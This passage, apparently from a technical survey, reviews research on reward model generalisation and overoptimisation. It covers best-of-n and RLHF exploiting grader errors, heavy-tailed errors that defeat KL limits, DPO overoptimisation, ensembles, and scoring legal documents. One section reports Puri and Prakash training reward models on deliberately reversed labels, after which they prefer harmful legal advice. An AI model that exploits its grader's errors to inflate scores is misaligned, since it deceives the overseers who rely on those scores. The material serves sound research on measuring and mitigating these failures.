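Net transfer subtracts a method's losses on the dataset it was trained on from its gains on other datasets, so a method that improves elsewhere but gets worse at its original task scores lower. In a method called SEAM, the larger model (the teacher) writes reasons and the smaller model (the student) uses them to choose the label. After training on HelpSteer3, the Llama student under SEAM scored 10.0 points higher than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful but 15.7 points lower on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer was −5.7.

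Plain training on the teacher's labels gave the same student a raw gain of 1.7 points, with transfer gains of 1.5 on Anthropic Helpful and 4.8 on UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls a model's internal states towards features peculiar to that dataset, and away from general knowledge the model had before. They propose a remedy called representation anchoring. It keeps a frozen copy of the student from before preference training and adds a penalty when the two models' internal states drift apart:

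loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance between the internal states.

The average covers the tokens of both responses, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. With λ at 0.0001, the raw gain rose to 3.6 points and the transfer gains to 8.2 and 7.9. Anchors ten and a hundred times stronger helped less, presumably because they limited how well the student could learn the preferences. Training took about 14% longer.

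But anchoring did not help everywhere. When Le and colleagues trained an anchored Qwen student on HelpSteer3, it beat its smaller teacher by 0.33 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.69 on UltraFeedback, but scored 2.61 points below it on Anthropic Helpful (56.8% against 59.4%). Training without anchoring did slightly better there, almost matching the teacher. A Qwen model of the student's size trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached only 58.4%, so the teacher's mistakes can't be the main cause. The preferences in HelpSteer3 seem to be a poor guide to those in Anthropic Helpful, at least for this model.

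The averages across the 24 moves show the same pattern. Changing the dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and using the teacher's labels instead of the original ones lowered it by a further 1.2 points under plain training and 0.2 under anchoring. Anchoring therefore removes most of the loss from the teacher's labels but not the loss from the change of dataset. Prompts, responses and labelling rules all differ between the datasets, so we can't tell from the study which of them causes that remaining loss. All six datasets consist of chat, so these figures don't measure the effect of moving from chat to statutes or contracts, which is probably a bigger change.

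### New wording and newer authors

Other experiments change only the responses. The mildest change is to reword them. Explicit reward models (the ordinary scalar kind) stay more accurate than implicit ones when responses are paraphrased or translated. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how a single training step affects responses outside the training pair.

In an explicit reward model, the score is the dot product of a weight vector u and the model's internal state h at the end of the response. If training changes only u, one step on a pair adds a small multiple of h(preferred) − h(rejected) to u. The score of any other response then changes in proportion to

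h(other) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)].

A paraphrase of the preferred response usually produces a similar internal state in the reward model, so its score rises too. The wording affects the score only through that state.

An implicit reward model scores a response by adding up token log-probabilities, and the probabilities at each position must sum to one. Suppose that after "The clause is", the model gives "void" a probability of 40%, "unenforceable" 40% and everything else 20%. Training on a preferred answer raises "void" to 60%. If the other options shrink in proportion, "unenforceable" falls to 27%. Each word contributes β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so "void" now adds 0.41β to the score and "unenforceable" subtracts 0.41β. Training has lowered the score of an answer that means nearly the same as the preferred one. Treating every word as a single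 token simplifies the example, but Razin and colleagues show that raising the score of one response can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

The advantage of explicit reward models over implicit ones did not carry over to new subjects. When Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on UltraFeedback and tested them on two mathematics datasets and one of computer code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. A likely reason is that an explicit reward model has an advantage only when unfamiliar text produces internal states similar to those produced by its training data. A paraphrased chat answer does, but a proof or a program may not, and then the model can use little of what it learned from the training pairs. If so, an explicit reward model should score a reworded legal answer more accurately than an unfamiliar kind of legal document.

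Responses also change when newer systems write them. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a fine-tuned judge grades as the systems it grades improve. Every pair contains one response that reaches the right answer and one that does not, so the criterion stays fixed. Both responses come from the same model, so the judge can't succeed by recognising the better model. One set of questions consists of competition mathematics problems, and the other of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law.

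Singh and colleagues divided the models that wrote the responses into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and a strong group of mostly newer or larger models, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three judge models, using three methods for each, on responses from one group or the other. On the mathematics problems, all nine judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones.

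That result alone could mean that strong models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. Two other comparisons suggest that this is not the only cause. Judges trained on strong responses beat judges trained on weak ones by up to 7.6 points when both graded the same strong responses. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong responses also did worse on weak responses than on strong ones, although weak responses should be easier to grade if their mistakes are more obvious. This drop was smaller than the one for judges trained on weak responses and tested on strong ones, so subtler mistakes may still explain part of the latter.

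This favours updating a judge when the systems it grades improve. The retrained judges were nearly as good as the old ones on old responses, and some were better. Continuing to train an old judge on new responses closed nearly all of the gap for two of the three models, so starting again was not always necessary. The strong group were open models from 2024 and early 2025, so the shift is now larger for a judge trained on such data than it was in the study.

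Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new responses to questions from their training, even though both sets of questions came from the same collection. Part of what they learned evidently applied only to the questions they were trained on. A firm that trains a judge on its standard contract-review questions should therefore test it on questions outside its training data, because testing it on the standard ones will overstate its accuracy on new questions.

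### When a criterion spreads to other subjects

Training a reward model on a narrow subject can also change how it grades answers far outside that subject. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two leading reward models, including the Skywork Llama model that tops RewardBench 2, on 1,000 pairs of answers to questions about either medicine or personal finance. A language model had written a sound answer and a harmful answer to each question, and Puri and Prakash deliberately marked the harmful one as preferred. One medical question is about a two-year-old who has had her first seizure during a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor must see her that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

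Puri and Prakash then tested the reward models on 100 pairs of legal advice answers written by a different language model. Before the extra training, the Skywork Llama model preferred the sound answer in every pair. After the medical training it preferred the harmful answer in 97% of pairs, and after the financial training in 100%. Language models show a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples leads to harmful behaviour in other areas.

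These figures show that a small number of examples can change a reward model's verdicts in another field, even though developers had built the original models with 26 million preference pairs. They don't show that ordinary preference data teach a reward model to prefer harm, because the researchers reversed the labels on purpose. The test used short exchanges of advice, so it didn't cover contracts or other long documents.

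It is less clear what the reward models learned. Puri and Prakash had matched the sound and harmful answers for length and hedging, so something in the advice itself probably carried over. It may have been reassurance rather than harmfulness in general, since the harmful answers were also more reassuring and a preference for reassurance would produce many of the same errors. On pairs built around eight broad questions, such as how to make money quickly, the Llama model preferred the harmful answer only 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. It also still chose the safe response in most cases on the safety part of RewardBench 2.

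The Llama model's overall score on that benchmark fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and to 79.0 after the financial training. Both scores are above the 77.9 that the study's other reward model received before it was altered. A developer who downloaded the altered Llama model and checked only its overall score would have no reason to suspect that it preferred harmful legal advice. Puri and Prakash did not train an assistant with it, so the effect on an assistant is unknown.

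The inversion can be seen in the angle between the model's internal state at the last token and the weight vector of the final layer. The score depends on this angle, and angles below 90° give positive scores. In the original Llama model, the angle across all eight advice subjects averaged 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. Because the internal states are about 145 units long, this 15° difference puts the sound answers about 37 points ahead. The harmful training first narrowed the gap and then reversed it. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap had shrunk by 70%, but the sound answers were still ahead. By the end, the harmful answers led by about one degree, or roughly three points.

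Harmless training also narrowed the gap between the scores of sound and harmful answers. As a control, Puri and Prakash used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as preferred. On the legal pairs, this reduced the sound answer's average lead from 37 points to 2.4, and the model now preferred the harmful answer in 13 of the 100 pairs. The politer answers tended to be vaguer as well as warmer, which may explain some of these errors. A company that adapts a reward model to its house style could run into the same problem. Any cut-off set on the old scores would no longer work, and the company would need to recheck the rankings on subjects that the new pairs did not cover.

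## How optimising against a grader changes its errors

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning favour responses that the reward model scores highly, so the responses they return are more overrated than a random sample would be. The responses in a test set are not chosen by score, so the model's accuracy on them doesn't measure this effect.

### How selection collects errors

Suppose the gold reward of each response, meaning its true quality, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy reward, meaning the grader's score, equals the gold reward plus an independent normal error. Under these assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy reward:

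gold gain = proxy gain × gold variance / (gold variance + error variance).

Suppose a reward model scores 16 responses, and each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is on average 2.50 above the mean. Half of that gain is higher quality, and the rest is error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, as might happen on unfamiliar text, the top score is further above the mean, but only a fifth of the gain is higher quality.

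| | Error deviation 1 | Error deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy on random pairs | 75% | 65% |
| Proxy gain from best of 16 | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Gold gain from best of 16 | 1.25 | 0.79 |

Selection works worse on the unfamiliar text, but a developer who looked only at scores would conclude that it works better, because the less accurate grader produces the larger improvement in score. With that grader, the developer would need more than 200 samples, instead of 16, to get a gold gain of 1.25.

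### What makes the gold reward fall

If a grader's errors were normal and independent of the response, more selection would never hurt, because a higher score would always make a better response more likely. But Gao and colleagues saw gold rewards fall in their experiments, so real errors can't meet both conditions.

The errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a response scores 10. It could be a good response (gold reward 1) with an error of 9, or a mediocre one (gold reward 0) with an error of 10. The table shows how many times more likely a score of 10 is if the response is good than if it is mediocre, under three common error distributions. Of these, only the Student-t distribution, with three degrees of freedom, is heavy-tailed.

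| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | more than 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

A very high score is very strong evidence of quality if the grader's errors are normally distributed, but almost no evidence if they follow a Student-t distribution, because an error of 100 is then almost as likely as an error of 99.

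*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves how the distribution of a grader's errors affects best-of-n when quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of quality. With normal errors, the quality of the chosen response approaches that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off below the limit. For example, if half of all responses are correct (gold reward 1) and half are not (gold reward 0), any given score is at most 2.7 times as likely for a correct response as for an incorrect one, so at most 73% of the chosen responses are correct. With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually returns to the average of unselected responses.

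How soon the gold reward falls back depends on how heavy the tails are. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 samples, it fell for every Student-t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising at 512 samples, although the theory implies that it eventually falls. A gold reward that rises up to the largest number of samples tested may therefore still fall with more samples.

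The size of a grader's errors can also depend on the quality of the response. If the errors are normally distributed but vary more at some quality levels, the highest scores come from the level where they vary most. Gui and colleagues show that if this level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than choosing at random. In four of six simulated settings where the worst responses had the largest errors, the gold reward fell from its peak, by 1.94 standard deviations in the worst case. One grader that failed this way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

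Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, put the same idea in terms of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the scores of both kinds follow normal distributions, with the higher mean for correct answers but the larger standard deviation for incorrect ones. With few samples the difference in means decides which kind wins, and with many samples the difference in spread does. The top incorrect score catches up with the top correct score at roughly

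n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. Reducing the incorrect answers' standard deviation to 1.3 raises n* to about 260. Pairwise accuracy only rises from 71% to 73%, so it is a poor guide to how many samples are safe. The formula for n* is an approximation for large n and does not give the exact n at which accuracy peaks.

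Pairwise accuracy can miss such a flaw because it averages over all responses, whereas best-of-n depends mostly on the highest-scoring ones. The chosen response comes from the top 1% of scores 15% of the time with 16 samples and 47% of the time with 64.

In tests on real reward models, this kind of failure was uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. All six involved writing code, and none involved IFEval, the test of explicit constraints. The worst case was InternLM2-7B, whose top-scoring program out of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. In these data, low pairwise accuracy was almost as good as a measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting n would help.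 A grader with low accuracy on a task is more likely to fail under selection, though one with high accuracy can also fail.

A change in input format can be enough to make accuracy fall when a reward model selects from more answers. Gui and colleagues had reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the Tulu reward model received each question and answer in the usual chat format, selecting from more answers did not measurably reduce accuracy. When it received the answers alone, accuracy peaked at four samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Hiding the question but keeping the chat format caused no clear fall, so the missing question doesn't fully explain the result. A reward model from the Skywork family was robust to both changes. A company that gives bare contracts to a reward model trained on conversations makes a similar change of format.

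### The founding experiment

To measure overoptimisation precisely, researchers need the gold reward at many levels of optimisation pressure, which would take a great many human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a gold reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised an assistant against each one.

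They measured optimisation pressure as d = √KL, where KL is the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n it follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives a d of 1.4 for 16 samples, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning the researchers measured KL during training. The gold reward rose and then fell with both methods, and these formulas fitted it well:

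- best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. Both depend on the reward model and take different values for the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, at about 1,400 samples. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak is 0.63, at about 12 samples, and 1,400 samples do no better than one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

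Proxy reward models that were larger or trained on more data gave higher gold rewards and were less prone to overoptimisation, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but it did not overoptimise sooner. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be applied to the other.

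One of the published examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy reward, 0.23, and its gold reward was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, whose gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, even though a sponge is the correct answer. The gold reward model therefore makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't measure them because it compares the proxy only with the gold model's labels, not with what people want.

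Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. If the reward model relies on a shortcut such as length, optimisation pushes the assistant past the point where longer answers are better, producing responses unfamiliar to the reward model even when the prompts are familiar. Optimising against a grader that already makes large errors on contracts would add this shift in responses to the existing shift in prompts.

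Heavy-tailed errors could also explain the fall, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found no clear sign of them in two open reward models. One of these, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors in Gao's experiment depended on the quality of the response. They did not test OpenAI's reward models, which may have had heavier tails.

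### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods train the assistant directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant itself as an implicit reward model. These methods do not search for high scores, so one might expect them to avoid overoptimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs with direct alignment algorithms. They trained models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the limit on KL loosened, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Many models performed best after a quarter of one pass through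 the data and got worse with further training. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, although a quadratic in d did about as well.

Rafailov and colleagues trace overoptimisation to how little the training data constrain the model. The loss depends only on the two responses in each pair, so training can shift probability towards responses that appear in no pair. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once and relied most on response length. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation, which suggests that the models also exploited other features. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

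An implicit reward model's pairwise accuracy poorly predicted the quality of its summaries. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy and quality were almost unrelated, and for IPO they were related only because larger models did better on both. GPT-4's judgements served as the gold standard for quality, so its biases affect the win rates.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not describe the effect with a simple formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the average gain in gold reward can't exceed

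σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward among possible responses, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The assumptions are that different responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards, and that whoever chose the pairs to compare did not know the rewards or the future prompt.

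To beat the starting model's mean gold reward, a model must move probability towards better responses, which increases its KL divergence from the starting model, K. The proof uses a standard inequality from information theory, which limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t to minimise this gives a limit of σ√(2K). In the example with 16 samples, K is 1.8 and the limit is 1.92, while selecting with a perfect grader would gain 1.77.

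The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the new prompt. The data contain no information about the other responses, so each of them has an expected reward equal to the mean. Even an ideal method can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This bound holds however developers train the reward model. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases in which a reward model comes within a constant factor of the bound.

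The value of p is low when new prompts call for responses unlike those in the training data. The table shows the limit that the data alone impose, without any constraint from optimisation pressure.

| Comparisons (M) | Overlap (p) | Relevant responses (2pM) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.01 | 6,000 | 4.17σ |
| 300,000 | 0.0001 | 60 | 2.87σ |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 | 600 | 3.58σ |
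| 30,000,000 | 0.0001 | 6,000 | 4.17σ |

If p falls by a factor of 100, restoring the limit on the gain in gold reward takes 100 times as many comparisons. A smaller p also reduces the useful amount of optimisation, because the limit stops rising once K reaches log(1 + 2pM). With 300,000 comparisons, best-of-n reaches this point at about 16,000 samples if p is 0.01 and about 165 if p is 0.0001. Further optimisation can raise the proxy reward but not the limit. The bound doesn't imply that the gold reward will fall, although Aouad and colleagues warn of that risk.

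Researchers tested the effect of M, the number of training pairs, in an updated version of Gao's experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold rewards, and the proxy reward models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The full training set had 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers varied the number of prompts so that M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward at any n.

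If the theory is right, this peak should rise in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a curve of this shape explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The data could not show which of the first two fitted better. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. An idealised form of reinforcement learning gave similar results.

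The fits were looser when the researchers added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The curve in √(log M) then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, and for the smallest proxy the curve in log M fitted slightly better. These results are more realistic because human labels are noisy too. Each curve is based on only ten trained reward models. In practice, nobody knows the gold reward well enough to stop exactly at the peak, so real gains would be smaller.

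The experiment did not vary p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts. The test prompts came from the same collection of chatbot conversations as the training prompts and covered the same topics in similar proportions, with about a third of each set on coding. The claim that the limit drops for a new type of document is therefore an inference from the theory, and nobody has measured p for a move from chat to contracts. The theory also assumes that responses are unrelated to each other, whereas a real reward model can apply what it learns from one contract to the next.

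### Limiting the pressure

The most common remedy is the KL penalty in the standard reinforcement learning objective. In Gao's experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty helps only a developer who already knows roughly where the gold reward peaks.

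A limit on KL divergence can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that an assistant can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in gold reward. Suppose the average score is 0 and one response in a billion scores above 1,000 by mistake. An assistant that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise answers as before, raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence is 0.15, less than the 0.19 from choosing the better of two samples. If scores were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

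Kwa and colleagues looked for a loophole in the Starling 7B reward model by searching for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence they found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the original model, and its average score would rise by only 0.03. They searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a better one may exist.

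Best-of-n is less exposed to this kind of failure because it can only return a response that the starting model produced. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This keeps the proxy reward from becoming extremely large at a small KL divergence, but it doesn't prevent the slow return to average quality that Gui and colleagues describe.

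For best-of-n, limiting the pressure means choosing a smaller n. Gui and colleagues labelled half of the data for each task, used it to decide whether to limit n and to what value, and tested the decision on the other half. In the six combinations with bad top scores, this raised the share of correct responses by 9 percentage points compared with always using 32 samples. Over all 65 combinations, the average gain was less than one point. A softer rule, which favours high-ranked responses but doesn't always take the top one, did about as well. Setting the limit requires correctness labels from the task itself, so a developer can't use chat data to set it for contracts.

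Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop sampling that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores of the sampled responses and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. On an unfamiliar kind of document, the higher-scoring group may not be the correct one. If the grader scores incomplete contracts higher on average than complete ones, the rule treats the incomplete ones as correct.

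### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine them: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the models' scores. The last two are pessimistic because they lower the score when the models disagree. Suppose three models give one response scores of 1, 1 and 7, and give another 2, 2 and 2. The mean favours the first response, 3 to 2, because one model greatly overrates it. The lowest score favours the second, 2 to 1, and so does the mean with a moderate variance penalty.

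*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that the gold reward rose and then fell under ordinary reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy. An ensemble of three reward models did better, and a single model with three output layers did about as well as the ensemble but took fewer resources to train.

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. In the example with an error deviation of 2, best of 16 gained 0.79 in gold reward. Averaging three reward models with independent errors would raise this to 1.16. If the three models shared half of their error variance, the gain would be 0.92, and if they shared all of it, the gain would stay at 0.79. Reward models trained on the same preference pairs probably share many errors on unfamiliar documents, because they learned the same shortcuts. A pessimistic rule would also miss these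 shared errors, because it relies on the models disagreeing. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

The theory of pessimistic scoring has a similar gap. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and others that optimising against an ordinary reward model can fail where optimising against a pessimistic one succeeds, provided that the preference data cover the relevant responses well enough. Chat data may not cover contracts at all. A pessimistic grader would then score every contract low, which is safer than overrating a bad one but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

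### Fresh labels on optimised outputs

A reward model usually learns from responses written before optimisation, few of which deserve a high score. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives this as the reason a reward model's high scores can stop matching human preferences. A direct remedy is to collect new human labels on the optimised assistant's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. The new labels correct the errors exposed by optimisation, including any that all members of an ensemble share.

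Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If an assistant covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, its gold reward should be higher by

β × d × log k.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Each round adds less benefit than the one before, and going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Retraining leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't recover the loss from independent errors in the Gaussian example.

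*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested iterated RLHF in simulations with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Restarting the assistant from the original model in each round was most reliable, although it limited how far the assistant could improve.

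The new labels have to come from people, or from some other source more reliable than the reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* describes collecting labels from people as expensive and slow even for ordinary chat. If lawyers worked at the pace of the experts in GDPval, 1,000 new comparisons of contracts could take them more than 1,000 hours in every round. Gao's reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and collecting that many would take twice as long.

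## Which assumptions of preference data fail for legal and compliance text

Anyone who uses a reward model to decide whether a legal document complies relies on six assumptions about preference data. These are often close enough to true for chat, but legal text can break each of them, sometimes without lowering the model's pairwise accuracy.

### Scores are comparable across documents

A pass mark works only if a score means the same thing for every document. Preference training doesn't ensure this, because it compares responses to the same prompt. If c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt x, then

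[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses this identity to prove that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores changes neither the training loss nor the pairwise accuracy. Suppose two companies each request a contract, and a reward model scores a compliant and a non-compliant version of each contract.

| | Compliant version | Non-compliant version |
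|---|---|---|
| Contract A | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Contract B | −0.4 | −1.8 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly, but no pass mark classifies all four documents correctly. Any mark low enough to pass the compliant version of B also passes the non-compliant version of A. Adding 3.5 to both of B's scores would make a pass mark of 2.5 work, but the average loss would still be 0.24, so nothing in training favours the more useful scores.

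Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the effect on six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters. They used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of individual chat responses from 0 to 4. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one part of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other. On the later dataset HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Better responses in HelpSteer2 could explain some of the increase. But differences between prompts accounted for a third to two-thirds of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, and almost none of the variation in the human ratings.

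However, the constants contain some information about quality across prompts, although the loss doesn't require it. The researchers also subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which removes the constant and leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. They then kept the top 30% of all responses by these adjusted scores. On HelpSteer, the average rating of the kept responses was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower than with the original scores. On IFEval, which tests explicit constraints, the share of kept responses that obeyed their constraints was 6 to 11 percentage points lower.

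A company could give every contract the same prompt, so that the prompt-dependent constant in the score is the same for all of them. In chat, replacing the real prompts with one fixed instruction removed most of the useful information. The correlation across prompts between the models' average scores and the average human ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. A chat answer is hard to judge without its question, so the loss may be smaller for a contract that states its own purpose.

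There are better ways to fix the constant. One is to train on ratings of individual responses. For the responses to one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts:

error = variance of the individual errors + (average score − average rating)².

Adding a constant to the scores changes only the second part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without that part. Including it raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points, although pairwise accuracy was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%). A developer comparing the two models by pairwise accuracy would therefore have chosen the one that selected lower-rated responses.

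Annotators can also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that this is compatible with the theory. In the example, a lawyer could compare the compliant version of B with the non-compliant version of A. The model gives the lawyer's correct choice a probability of only 9%, so training on this comparison would move the two contracts towards a common scale. The lawyer would still have to decide what score a contract needs to pass.

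Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, obtain a pass mark by letting annotators reject every response on offer. They fix the score of rejection at 0, so that the chance of choosing response i is

e^r(i) / (1 + sum of e^r(j) over all responses j).

A positive score then means that annotators would accept the response more often than they would reject it. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, this method accepted 70% fewer unsatisfactory responses than ordinary best-of-n. For contracts, a score of zero would be a legal pass mark only if annotators rejected documents for breaking the law and for no other reason.

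Training on absolute feedback doesn't guarantee better scores across prompts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, *WildReward*, on user satisfaction, which a language model inferred from users' follow-up messages. It separated satisfactory from unsatisfactory answers across conversations better than Bradley–Terry models did, but the test labels came from much the same process as the training labels. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used WildReward to select HelpSteer responses, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.24, compared with 3.20 to 3.33 for the other six models.

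### Merits can offset defects

Annotators who compare chat answers weigh strengths against weaknesses, and a reward model learns to do the same. Suppose it gives a contract one point for each of ten mandatory requirements and up to two points for style. A plain contract that meets all ten requirements scores 10. A polished one that meets only nine scores 11, even though it doesn't comply. The Bradley–Terry model then implies a 73% chance that people prefer the polished contract.

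*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists compressing all qualities into one number as a limitation of reward models. A single number can still reflect a strict requirement if the weights are right. If each requirement were worth three points, the polished contract would score 29 and the plain one 30, and a pass mark of 30 would give the correct result regardless of style. But those weights depend on the annotators' choices, and under the NVIDIA guidelines, annotators should judge errors by their overall impact.

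The guide suggests separate scores for qualities such as safety and accuracy. For a contract, a developer could train a reward model to score each requirement separately, then pass the document only if the lowest score is high enough. Rubrics apply the same idea to AI judges.

Another solution is to change how the preferred response is chosen. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) builds LRB by comparing answers on four qualities in a fixed order: whether the answer attempts the question, whether the supplied passages support it, whether it is correct and whether it is complete. The first quality on which two answers differ decides the preference, so a complete answer can't win if its claims have less support. If the passages don't contain the answer, abstention beats any attempt.

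Under this order, an answer that is fully supported by the passages but reaches the wrong legal conclusion ranks above a correct answer with one unsupported side remark. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that other rules would make different trade-offs. The rule determines only the labels, and a reward model can learn the rule's priorities only from pairs in which each answer is better on a different quality. If the better-supported answer is usually also the more complete one, a model that mainly rewards completeness will fit most of the labels.

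Some legal tests weigh one factor against another. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking their cost into account. Offsetting is reasonable there, but not for the mandatory contract terms listed in Article 28. A grader has to apply both kinds of rule, sometimes to the same document.

### Annotators can recognise quality

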